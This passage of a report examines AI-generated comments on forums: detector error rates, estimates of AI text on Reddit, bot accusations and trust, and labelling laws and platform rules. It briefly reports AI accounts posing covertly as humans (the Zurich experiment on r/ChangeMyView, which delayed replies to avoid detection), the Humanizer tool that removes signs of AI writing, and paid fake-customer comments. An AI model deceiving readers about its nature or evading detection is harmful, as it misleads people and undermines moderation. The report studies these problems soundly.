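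Detectors may also wrongly flag autistic people's writing more often than other people's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that, among 59,947 Reddit posts, a detector flagged 1.9% of those by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of those by other users. The difference is small, and the detector was an old one that OpenAI built for GPT-2. The researchers acknowledge that some posts might really have been AI-generated.

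None of these results gives a commercial detector's false-positive rate on comments as short as the one about legalised theft. Detectors are likely to perform worse on comments that short. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* reports that its best classifier, trained on social media messages, had an AUROC about 7.5% higher on messages of more than 150 characters than on those of around 50.

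### How much of Reddit is AI-generated

Estimates of AI text on Reddit are much lower than for sites with longer or more professional writing. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on text from 12 language models and ran it on about 2.4 million posts from 2022 to 2024. On Medium, a site for articles and blogs, the share of posts flagged as AI-generated rose from 1.77% to 37.03%. On the question-and-answer site Quora, it rose from 2.06% to a peak of 38.95% in August 2023, then fell to about 20% by the autumn of 2024. Among Reddit comments, it rose only from 1.31% to 2.45% by July 2024.

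In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 9 million Reddit comments from the same three years in 51 large communities. They flagged a comment only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT gave it at least a 99% probability of being AI-generated. The highest monthly share of flagged comments was 8.46%, on r/teenagers in February 2023, followed by 7.69% on r/malefashionadvice that July. Debate communities had the lowest shares, and the highest peak among them was 1.28%, on r/politics. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go to such communities to express their own views. A small fraction of users often accounted for much of the AI text, so a community's share may depend on a few accounts.

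In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (September 2026), Ibrahim and Zaki examined whether AI had replaced people who answer questions on Reddit. They compared communities that give factual advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby communities such as r/knitting. If AI-generated answers had been accumulating, comments in the advice communities should have come to look more machine-like relative to those in the hobby communities. The study is not a third estimate, though it is easy to misread as one.

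The researchers ran detectors on 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25 and compared average scores rather than labelling each comment as human or AI-generated, so that a detector's constant bias against some group of writers would cancel out. To convert a change in score into a share of texts, they measured how much higher known AI text scored than human text. GPT-4o posts, for instance, scored 2.48 units higher. The average for real posts in the advice communities rose by 0.053 units relative to the hobby communities, which implies that the AI-generated share grew by about 2 percentage points more there (0.053 / 2.48).

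There was no such rise for comments. With the detector Binoculars, the estimated difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 2.2).

This comparison between communities does not give the overall share of AI-generated comments. If that share had risen from nothing to 10% in both groups, the estimated difference would still be zero. Ibrahim and Zaki say they cannot tell what share of Reddit is AI-generated.

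Their detectors also missed a lot of AI text. When the researchers had four models write replies to real posts, Fast-DetectGPT reliably detected only GPT-4o's, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. Binoculars reliably detected replies from both GPT-4o and Claude, but not from the other two models. Large numbers of comments from DeepSeek-V3 could therefore have gone largely undetected. La Cava and colleagues also used Fast-DetectGPT, so their estimates may be too low for the same reason, although the comments they analysed were longer.

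Pangram analysed text that users of its browser extension, who had agreed to share their results, saw between April and June 2026. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* puts the sample at 1,002,627 items. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, Pangram's detector classified 3% of Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones. On LinkedIn the figures were 30% and 41%. 404 Media adds that on both sites, posts that start a discussion were much more likely to be AI-generated than the comments beneath them. Reddit's overall figures therefore probably overstate the share among comments.

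Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues that the results are a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are likely to avoid or block accounts that post AI text. This is plausible, but nobody has checked it against a random sample of users. People who install a detector might also work in technology or marketing, where AI text may be more common. Pangram benefits when people worry about AI text, and 404 Media discloses that Pangram used to advertise there.

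| Source | Texts | Period | Share flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Medium articles | October 2024 | 37.03% |
| Sun and colleagues | Quora answers | Autumn 2024 | About 20% |
| Sun and colleagues | Reddit comments | July 2024 | 2.45% |
| La Cava and colleagues | Long comments on r/teenagers | February 2023 | 8.46% |
| *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* | LinkedIn posts of 50 words or more | June 2025 to February 2026 | 23.16% |
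| The Decoder (Pangram's data) | Reddit texts of 50 to 250 words | April to June 2026 | 3% |
| The Decoder (Pangram's data) | Reddit texts of more than 250 words | April to June 2026 | 13% |

### What detector errors do to the estimates

A short calculation can correct an estimate for both kinds of detector error. If q is the share of all texts flagged, and s and f are again the shares of AI and human texts that the detector flags, the actual share of AI texts is:

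b = (q − f) / (s − f)

Sun and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 1.70% of 53,321 human-written texts from Reddit. It flagged 2.45% of Reddit comments from July 2024, but if it catches 98% of AI text, roughly its accuracy on their benchmark, the actual share would be about 0.8% after correcting for these errors. The same correction lowers the figure for Medium only from 37.03% to 36.6%, because AI text is far more common there.

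The correction depends on the detector's false-positive rate, which nobody knows exactly. For most of 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit comments. That is less than its measured false-positive rate of 1.70%, so the formula would give a negative amount of AI text. The actual false-positive rate on those comments was evidently no more than about 1.3%. Using 1.3% instead of 1.70% raises the estimate for July 2024 by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%.

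Pangram's figure of 3% for shorter Reddit texts is just as sensitive.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Actual share if the detector catches 90% of AI text | Actual share if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Pangram's estimate) | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

A 3% false-positive rate could account for the whole result. Pangram's estimate of its own accuracy makes that unlikely, but the result is no more reliable than that estimate. The 13% figure for longer texts is much more reliable, because even with a 2% false-positive rate, the corrected figure would be about 12.5% if the detector catches 90% of AI text.

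*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* handles the problem properly by using two detectors, estimating their errors separately for different kinds of page, and carrying the uncertainty through to the final result. It estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. That figure covers web pages of all kinds, including those of government sites and dog-walking businesses, rather than forums specifically.

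Methods that set a minimum length exclude most Reddit comments. La Cava and colleagues required at least 250 tokens, which left about a quarter of the comments they had collected. Ibrahim and Zaki required at least 200 characters, and in 2024–25 only 44% of comments in the advice communities and 27% in the hobby communities were that long. Pangram's figures cover only texts of at least 50 words. The comment about legalised theft has 138 characters, which is too short for all three.

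## 2023 to 2026: accusations of being AI and their effect on trust

The comment about legalised theft is too short for most detectors, so a reader who suspects that a machine wrote it is largely guessing. Many people voice such suspicions anyway. People had been calling each other bots for years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by then the word had become an insult.

### How "bot" became an insult

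For *You are a Bot!* (2023), Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner collected about 22 million English Twitter replies containing the word "bot", posted between April 2007 and December 2022. They labelled 2,000 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which picked out about 9.1 million accusations.

Until 2016, most accusers had automation in mind. The researchers looked for the words people used in the most similar contexts to "bot". In those years, the words included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and "Russian" joined them in 2018. "Parody" was on the list every year from 2019 to 2022. By then, "you're a bot" and "you're a parody" seem to have become much the same kind of remark, although one is about who or what wrote a comment and the other is about whether it is sincere.

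The targets of the accusations changed too. Early accusers targeted accounts that repeated "follow me i follow you" and companies that answered every complaint with the same sentence. In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of accused tweets concerned political disputes, such as vaccines or the US election. In most of the other seven, people accused each other of being bots.

Among 2,670 pairs of American users, most accusations of being AI went from left-leaning users to right-leaning ones. Left-leaning users also accused one another fairly often, while right-leaning users rarely did. The totals depend partly on how many people from each side were arguing, so they don't show that left-leaning users were quicker to accuse.

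To check whether the accusations were accurate, Assenmacher and colleagues ran Botometer, software that estimates how automated an account looks, on 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused of being bots. More of these accounts scored near the human end of the scale than near the bot end. From 2017 onwards, the number of accusers was barely correlated with the score (a rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.23 before 2017). Botometer makes mistakes, and the data exclude accounts that had already disappeared from Twitter, some of which were presumably bots. The accusers may therefore have been right more often than the scores suggest, but even many accusations were poor evidence that an account was a bot.

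### Opposite signs of AI

By the mid-2020s people were accusing each other of using language models. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons accusers give. It draws on all 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors placed, from October 2024 to September 2026, on pages they believed contained AI-generated text, and on 74 surveys from high school students and undergraduates in Vermont. Some students filled in the survey both before and after a workshop, so the 74 may represent as few as 44 people.

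More than 90% of the survey respondents thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. But they disagreed about whether AI writing was flowery with long sentences or plain with short ones, and whether grammatical errors or a lack of them suggested AI. They agreed most about neutrality, describing AI text as "super neutral" and without emotions or opinions. Wikipedia editors looked for nearly the opposite, flagging pages for a "promotional tone" or for being "too enthusiastic".

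Morgenstern and colleagues explain this with the linguistic idea of pragmatic infelicity, in which a sentence is well formed but wrong for its setting. Friends expect each other to care about a subject, so a detached message seems artificial. An encyclopaedia should be detached, so an enthusiastic sentence stands out. The students' wording supports this, because they often complained that a text was "too" detailed or "overly" friendly, rather than just detailed or friendly. If the idea is right, the comment about legalised theft would arouse much more suspicion in an encyclopaedia article than under a newspaper story, regardless of who wrote it.

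The two groups could both be right despite contradicting each other, because one language model could easily write gushing encyclopaedia articles and noncommittal messages about friendship. Some of the editors' reasons also have little to do with fit. A citation to a nonexistent source, or a stray remark from a chatbot conversation, is evidence of where the text came from in any setting. The study did not test whether the tags were right, so it cannot show how often editors relied on good evidence.

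Only 6,046 of the tags came with a reason, and the reasons grew shorter. In January and February 2026, 63% to 78% of tags had a reason of at least four words. By August and September only 20% to 26% did, and many others had just a link. Early links mostly led to "Signs of AI writing", an essay listing features that suggest AI use, while later ones mostly led to a noticeboard where editors coordinate the removal of AI text. The page's author can learn from a noticeboard link that other editors have noticed the page, but not what is wrong with it. The discussion on the noticeboard may be detailed, however, so a short reason is not necessarily weak.

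The essay also seems to have standardised what editors write. Morgenstern and colleagues fitted Heaps' law, V = KN^β, where V is the number of different words in a collection, N is the total number of words, and K and β are constants. A lower β means that people reuse the same vocabulary more. It was 0.44 for reasons that cited the essay and 0.60 for the rest, so doubling the amount of text would increase the number of different words by about 36% in the first group and 52% in the second.

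These figures mostly reflect three very active editors out of 797, who placed about 70% of the tags. Among the other editors, the shift towards bare links still appeared, but about two months later, so the habit probably spread to them from those three.

A published list of signs of AI writing also helps people avoid suspicion. Humanizer, a free add-on for AI agents, removes the features listed in the Wikipedia essay. Someone hiding their use of AI can run it in seconds, but a person who has always used dashes has no reason to think of using it.

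### "This feels very chatgpt"

The Vermont survey included a short argument about ghosting (cutting off contact without explanation). Person A says it is never acceptable. Person B replies that it can be a safe way to set boundaries, and A answers, "this feels very chatgpt". Asked why A said this, many students pointed to B's dashes or lack of a firm opinion. Others thought A wanted to end the argument. One student wrote that such a remark "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

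Morgenstern and colleagues do not count how many students took the remark as a rebuke. They also asked what effect the remark had on the conversation, which encouraged students to describe it as a rebuke. Still, the students' interpretation matches what happened to the word "bot" on Twitter.

Like "calling Poe", the remark dismisses the author without answering the argument. But people are accused of parody when their comments are extreme, whereas B's comment seemed artificial partly because it was moderate. The remark is also harder to rebut than an accusation of parody. Someone accused of parody can show that they are sincere by continuing to defend the view, but a chatbot could write that defence too.

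### AI text that nobody suspects

Readers might trust AI-written comments less because the writing is worse, or because they believe a machine wrote them. To isolate the effect of the writing, an experiment has to show people AI text without telling them that AI wrote it.

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) compared six real posts from before 2020 with AI revisions of them. Two language models revised each post under four instructions, and 214 people rated a mix of originals and revisions on a five-point scale. On average, AI revision raised trustworthiness ratings by 0.016 points (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125), so any overall effect was probably very small. When later asked about authorship, participants recognised only 43% of the revised posts as AI-revised and wrongly attributed 22% of the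 originals to AI.

The wording of the instruction mattered more. Posts to which the model had added an idea scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness than posts it had simply refined, although the original author had neither supplied nor checked the idea. Participants recognised the model's work in 45% of posts when it had been told not to sound like AI, compared with 39% after a plain request to refine.

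LinkedIn readers do not seem to avoid AI-assisted posts. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* compared posts by the same author. Posts received about 1.5% more reactions and comments for every 0.1 rise in a detector's AI score, which runs from 0 to 1. Ten features, chiefly length and the absence of links, accounted for 92% of this association, so an author who wrote longer posts by hand might get just as much engagement.

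### Suspicion without AI text

Suspicion of AI can lower trust even when people wrote everything. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment, led by Maurice Jakesch, that used Airbnb host profiles written entirely by people. Participants who believed that AI had written some of the profiles trusted the hosts they associated with AI less. Participants who believed that AI had written every profile showed no such distrust. This "Replicant Effect" is worrying for forums because nearly all of them now mix human and AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) makes the same point about Amazon, where readers can suspect any book and have no reliable way to check.

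*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review, describes a study in which AI-suggested replies made e-mail correspondence more efficient and more positive. But people trusted their correspondent less if they suspected that AI was involved.

Results are more mixed when researchers tell readers that AI wrote something. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people had already suspected it. But in two experiments on relationship advice, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that participants' ratings did not depend on whether they believed the author was an AI or a person. They rated the AI-written advice higher overall and the human-written advice higher for emotional empathy.

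Readers' reactions may depend partly on what they want from a text. Advice can be useful whoever wrote it, but an apology has little value unless someone means it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant could not help doubting the sincerity of an apology written with even a little AI. Another lowered their rating of a well-written text because it seemed to have no soul once they knew AI was involved.

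*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that labelling a message as AI-assisted made its sender seem less competent. The label also generally made senders seem colder, but boasts and accusations were exceptions. The paper's explanation is that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, good or bad. If this also holds for comments, someone who thinks a chatbot wrote the attack on libraries may consider the person who posted it less sincere, but also less hostile.

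### Replies and participation

Some experiments have put AI into live discussions. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) assigned 221 students to nine threads that stayed open for four days. Three threads had only human members, three included AI agents with no particular character, and three included agents that imitated particular kinds of people.

| | People only | Generic AI | AI with personas |
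|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but received no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Replies to other people, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Willingness to take part again (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Thought that someone was an AI | 61% | 66% | 64% |

The agents answered many people whom everyone else had ignored, and the differences in willingness to take part again were not statistically significant. Suspicion was almost as common without any AI as with it. It could be this common without widespread paranoia, because each human-only thread had about 24 members. If a student had just a 4% chance of suspecting each of the other 23, independently, the chance of suspecting at least one would be 1 − 0.96^23, or 61%.

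Suspicion hardly varied between the threads, so the experiment cannot show how it affects participation. The discussions were also about pleasant subjects such as Thanksgiving, and people may mind an AI more in an argument about politics.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 680 Americans, in groups of five, discussed pets, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and others had one of four writing aids, such as a chatbot or suggested replies. All four aids made comments longer, but none improved readers' opinion of the discussion, and two made the comments seem less informative. Participants thought that about 14% of the other users were using AI in groups without these tools, and 38% to 44% in groups with them. Because the tools changed both the comments and how much AI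 use participants suspected, either could have lowered the ratings.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that contributed missing arguments to ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare. The bot widened the range of arguments even when the researchers openly labelled it as AI. Ibrahim and Zaki found that requests for factual help on Reddit did not decline after ChatGPT's release.

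The fear of lost trust is stronger where people seek sympathy. *PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI writing aid for online mental health support. Participants, who knew these communities, worried that if such tools became common, members would doubt every reply, including those written without help. The paper calls this "authorship spillover". It is a prediction, not a measured effect, but the Airbnb experiment suggests that it could be right.

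### The liar's dividend

Doubt about what is real can also help people with something to hide, because they can dismiss true reports as fake, a benefit called the "liar's dividend." These denials become more believable as the public hears more about fakes.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician involved made this false claim. Some statements stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while others blamed political opponents. Both kinds increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. In one of the experiments, 44% of people who read about the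 scandal said they would not support the politician, and the false claim reduced this to between 32% and 34%, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*.

The liar's dividend applies to text, but it may depend less on fear of fakes than its name implies. The false claims did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, and they did not lower trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues say only that the claims worked at least as well as a plain denial. Some participants may have wanted an excuse to stay loyal.

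The experiments concerned news stories about politicians, not comments. Comments look even easier to disown, since there is seldom a recording or a reporter to confirm them. A councillor who receives fifty hostile comments from fifty real residents could tell the library board that a chatbot wrote them all. Someone who regrets posting the remark about legalised theft could also blame a chatbot, much as others say they were only joking. No one has tested whether audiences would believe either excuse.

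### The case for suspicion and its cost

Suspicion is sometimes justified, as the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView showed. Such projects are easy to run in a community that never questions anyone. When readers who notice a strange account say nothing, everyone else has to discover it on their own, as many of the people who answered thegentlemetre had to.

How often an accuser is right depends heavily on the share of posts that are AI-assisted. In Joos and colleagues' experiment, readers attributed 43% of AI-assisted posts and 22% of human ones to AI. If readers judged the same way in a forum where 5% of posts were AI-assisted, only about 9% of their accusations would be correct. If the share were 40%, close to Pangram's figure for long LinkedIn posts, about 56% would be correct. That accuracy could justify a closer look at an account, but hardly a public accusation, and in most forums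 the share is probably closer to 5%.

The best figures on false accusations come from schools. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers reported this as white or Latino teenagers. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 Reddit posts in which students described false accusations. About 90% of the posts were negative in tone, and together they drew 4,893 comments. Neither source gives a reliable rate, because some of these students may have been lying and those with a grievance are the most likely to post. People tell similar stories outside schools. *RealityTest* (2026) collected Reddit threads that include one by a dating app user whose match took him for a bot and stopped replying.

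People writing in a second language are especially at risk of being wrongly accused of using AI. Detectors have often wrongly flagged their essays, although *Style as a Confound* (2026) warns that most comparisons with native speakers are confounded by differences in topic and personal style. Human accusers may be no fairer. The Vermont students listed both strange wording and flawless grammar as signs of AI, so second-language writers could attract suspicion whether or not they correct their mistakes. Translation software may not help either. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors in which accuracy on human-written text fell from 96% to 76% when the text had been machine-translated into English.

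False accusations probably silence some of these people, but there is little evidence. Assenmacher and colleagues called for research on how bot accusations affect the accused, but later studies mostly measure what readers think rather than what the accused do next. There are small signs that fear of suspicion changes how people write. Morgenstern and colleagues, who study such accusations, write that they became "hyper-aware of every em dash" while drafting their paper.

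## 2022 to 2026: labels, forum rules and proof of being human

Readers would have less reason to accuse one another if they had better evidence than a commenter's style. Since 2022, platforms, governments and forum moderators have tried labels, bans and identity checks. Each remedy depends on someone's cooperation, and most address either whether a comment is sincere or who or what wrote it, but not both.

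| Remedy | Who has to act | What it can tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Parody label | The author or the platform | The author is not serious |
| AI label | The model's maker, or whoever publishes the text | A model wrote or altered the text |
| Ban on AI comments | Members and moderators | Comments are supposed to come from people |
| Check on suspected bots | The account's owner | A person was present at the check |
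| Personhood credential | An issuer, the site and its members | A real person holds the account, and has few others there |

### Parody accounts on X

In early November 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter (now X), announced that it would ban accounts that impersonated people without a parody label. Days later the company began selling the blue tick, which had previously marked accounts whose identity it had checked. Someone bought one for a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company apologised for the confusion. Musk then told parodists to put "parody" in their account's name as well as its description. X added a label for parody accounts in January 2025. Its rival Bluesky also requires parodists to identify themselves.

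These labels depend on parodists knowing that they might be mistaken for someone else. In June 2024 two teenagers created an X account for a parody police department in Deer Park, a village they had invented, and X gave the account a verification badge. When they learned that Texas has a real Deer Park, they announced that the account was a parody, and it lost the badge.

X's rules target impersonation, so they do little about the confusion Nathan Poe described. The comment about legalised theft, like parodies of creationists, imitates a type of person rather than a specific individual, so its author could post it on X without a label.

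Some evidence suggests that a humour label works when people see it. In 2019 the communication researchers Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen tested several warnings on inaccurate political posts. A notice that the publisher described itself as a humour source reduced belief in the posts, especially among people inclined to believe them. Warnings from fact-checkers or other users had no detectable benefit. The experiments did not test X's labels, or whether readers still found the posts funny.

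### California's attempt to label satire

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed three laws on election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Kohls challenged two of them in court.

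The first, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" audio or visual content about an election sue its distributor. It did not cover written comments. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label at least as large as the largest other text on screen, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Kohls's lawyers say on the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* page that a label that size would not have fitted on his videos.

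Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked California's law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections. But a law that restricts political speech must use the least restrictive means, and Mendez found that California had not shown why fact-checking, public education or existing laws, such as those on defamation, would fail. The law also punished fakes that might harm a candidate while permitting flattering ones. His October 2024 order had found that the law probably compelled speech unlawfully.

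California argued that the law did not cover Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs because parody does not pretend to be an authentic recording. The plaintiffs replied that it did cover them. Mendez agreed and ruled for them, partly because ordinary people had mistaken their videos for real ones and the state had earlier conceded that a voter might believe the Harris video.

The ruling leaves open whether another law could require a label on satire. It comes from one trial court, and the injunction protects Kohls and the other plaintiffs, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Free Speech Victory*. Mendez suggested that California could write a narrower law, such as one limited to false statements about when or where to vote. He also struck down the second law, AB 2655, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) describes as requiring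 platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to elections. That law excluded satire altogether, but critics feared that cautious platforms would have removed anything resembling it, according to Legal Newsline.

Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented other plaintiffs, argues that a compulsory label defeats the point of satire. This is a reasonable objection to a large banner, which reveals the joke before the audience of a deadpan parody can discover it. The counterargument is that people who never discover the joke are left with a false belief, and under Poe's law the author should expect some people to miss it.

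The weight of each argument depends on where the label goes and whom the post might harm. A word in the account's name spoils a joke less than a banner across the picture does. The case for labelling impersonations is stronger than the case for labelling every joke, because a fabricated statement attributed to a real candidate can damage that candidate, whereas the library parody attributes nothing to an identifiable person. X can also require labels that California cannot, because the First Amendment restricts governments and not private companies.

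### What the EU requires of forum comments

The European Union's AI Act deals with provenance. Its Article 50 distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and make them available, from deployers, who use them for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity. Three of its duties bear on online comments:

1. Providers must design AI that converses with people to tell them it is AI, unless that is obvious.
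2. Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can recognise them, and must make a means of detection available. A watermark is one way to do this.
3. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The EU's AI Act does not require an ordinary person who posts a chatbot's comment to label it. The Act excludes purely personal use, and the examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include people who make deepfakes for social media in a personal capacity. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, interprets the exclusion in the same way. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as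 a professional. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

If a property company wanted a library's site and had a chatbot write public comments in favour of closing the library, it would probably have to label them, because it would be using AI professionally to publish opinions about a public service. It could avoid this only if someone with relevant knowledge had checked the substance of the comments, including the facts, and an identifiable person or organisation took editorial responsibility for them. A spelling check would not be enough. The forum would have no duty under the Act to label the comments, because it only hosts them.

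The exemption for edited text is sensible if labels are meant to stop readers being misled about who is responsible for a statement, because a named editor is accountable for an article regardless of how much of it a model wrote. However, readers can then infer little from a missing label about how a text was produced.

The Act has a lighter rule for satirical deepfakes. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" satirical work, its deployer must still disclose the use of AI but can do so in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work. The European Commission excludes from this rule anything whose nature may be unclear to the audience, so deadpan satire may therefore need the ordinary label. The Act has no equivalent rule for AI-written satire, which needs a label only if it meets the same conditions as other text, including that it aims to inform the public.

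The guidelines list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves. A provider who can't predict whether an agent will interact with people must design it to disclose that it is an AI wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt. The guidelines' examples include a study of whether people can distinguish a speaking AI from a human, so the Act might not prevent every covert experiment like the one from Zurich.

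All three duties apply as of December 2026. Article 50 took effect on 2 August. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed only the second duty, until 2 December, and only for systems already on the market by 2 August. Providers and deployers who break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

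It is too early to know how well the rules work. The guidelines exempt very short outputs, such as single words and captions, from marking. The 23-word library comment is probably long enough to require marking, but a watermark is hard to detect in a text that short. Labels also put people who comply at a disadvantage, because readers in most experiments trusted a text less after learning that AI had helped to write it.

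### China's broader rules

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to ordinary users as well as companies. AI services must add visible labels to much of what they generate and hidden labels to file metadata, the information stored alongside the content. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and add a visible notice that the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated.

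| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Person posting a chatbot's comment for themselves | No duty to label | Must declare it |
| Company posting AI text on a public matter | Must label it, unless it has had proper human review | Must declare it |
| Platform hosting the comment | Encouraged to preserve labels | Must check for labels and add a notice |
| Satire | Lighter label for evidently satirical deepfakes | No separate rule |

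The Chinese rules would cover the library comment if a model wrote it, no matter who posted it. Enforcing them is harder because text copied from a chatbot into a comment box loses any file metadata, so the platform must rely on the user's honesty or on signs in the text that AI wrote it.

Like any detector's flag, the "suspected" notice will therefore often be wrong where AI-generated comments are rare. A notice from the platform may also do more damage than a stranger's accusation, because readers are likely to assume that the platform knows which comments are AI-generated.

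### Reddit's checks on suspected bots

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Permitted bots would carry an "[App]" label. Accounts that behaved like undisclosed bots would have to show that a person was behind them or face restrictions.

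Most members would never see such a request, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The first methods were passkeys (login keys stored on a user's device) and Face ID, Apple's face recognition. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, Huffman promised that no method would reveal a member's real identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to an outside company. However, age-verification laws in Britain, Australia and some US states may require government ID.

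These checks show that someone was there to unlock a device, but not that the person wrote the account's comments or has only one account, since a single phone can hold passkeys for many accounts. According to longform.social, Reddit does not forbid AI-written comments, although moderators of individual communities may.

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed Reddit's human check, because each had a researcher behind it. That seems right, though Reddit might not have asked them to take it. One of the signals Reddit uses to decide which accounts to check is how fast they post. This could have caught thegentlemetre, but the Zurich software deliberately delayed its replies.

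Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Novaknown. The figure doesn't include how many bots Reddit's filters miss or how many people they remove by mistake, so it can't be used to judge their accuracy.

In July 2026 Chen reported in Engadget that Reddit would also use AI to combat AI (*Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, 2026). Any filter on the site has to deal with advertisers who pose as satisfied customers. This covert marketing has become more attractive because chatbots quote Reddit when people ask for recommendations. On 2 November Novaknown found one seller offering upvotes for 2 cents and comments from established accounts for 20 cents, though the advertisement does not prove that the comments stay up.

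A filter that misses some deceptive comments can still be useful, because it makes each one that gets through more expensive. If a comment costs c and the filter removes a share d of them, each surviving comment costs c / (1 − d). At 20 cents a comment, a filter that removed 90% would raise that cost to $2. This might deter someone who wants thousands of comments, but it would be unlikely to deter a company that needs five good ones in the right thread.

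### Forums that ban AI comments

Some forums forbid AI-written comments. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asks members not to post generated or AI-edited comments because the site is meant for conversation between humans. Hacker News's rule is much stricter than the EU's. It applies even to people who wrote every argument themselves and asked a chatbot only to correct their English, so it may most affect those writing in a second language.

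A ban on AI-generated comments tells honest members what the forum expects and lets moderators remove such a comment without deciding whether it is sincere or useful. It does not help moderators recognise these comments, and the ban on r/ChangeMyView did not stop the Zurich researchers from posting them. Hacker News also tells members to email the moderators if they suspect covert promotion or similar manipulation, rather than accusing others in the thread. This reduces the harm to people wrongly suspected, but other readers may not hear of a well-founded suspicion.

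Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release, because many looked plausible but were wrong. In May 2023 the company that runs the site told its volunteer moderators to stop suspending people on the basis of AI detectors, because it believed the detectors were wrongly flagging too many human answers. Many moderators thought this made the ban unenforceable and went on strike from June to August. The company was right that detectors of that period made many mistakes, but the moderators also had a point, because a ban they can't enforce even with good evidence mainly restrains people who would have obeyed it anyway.

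### Personhood credentials

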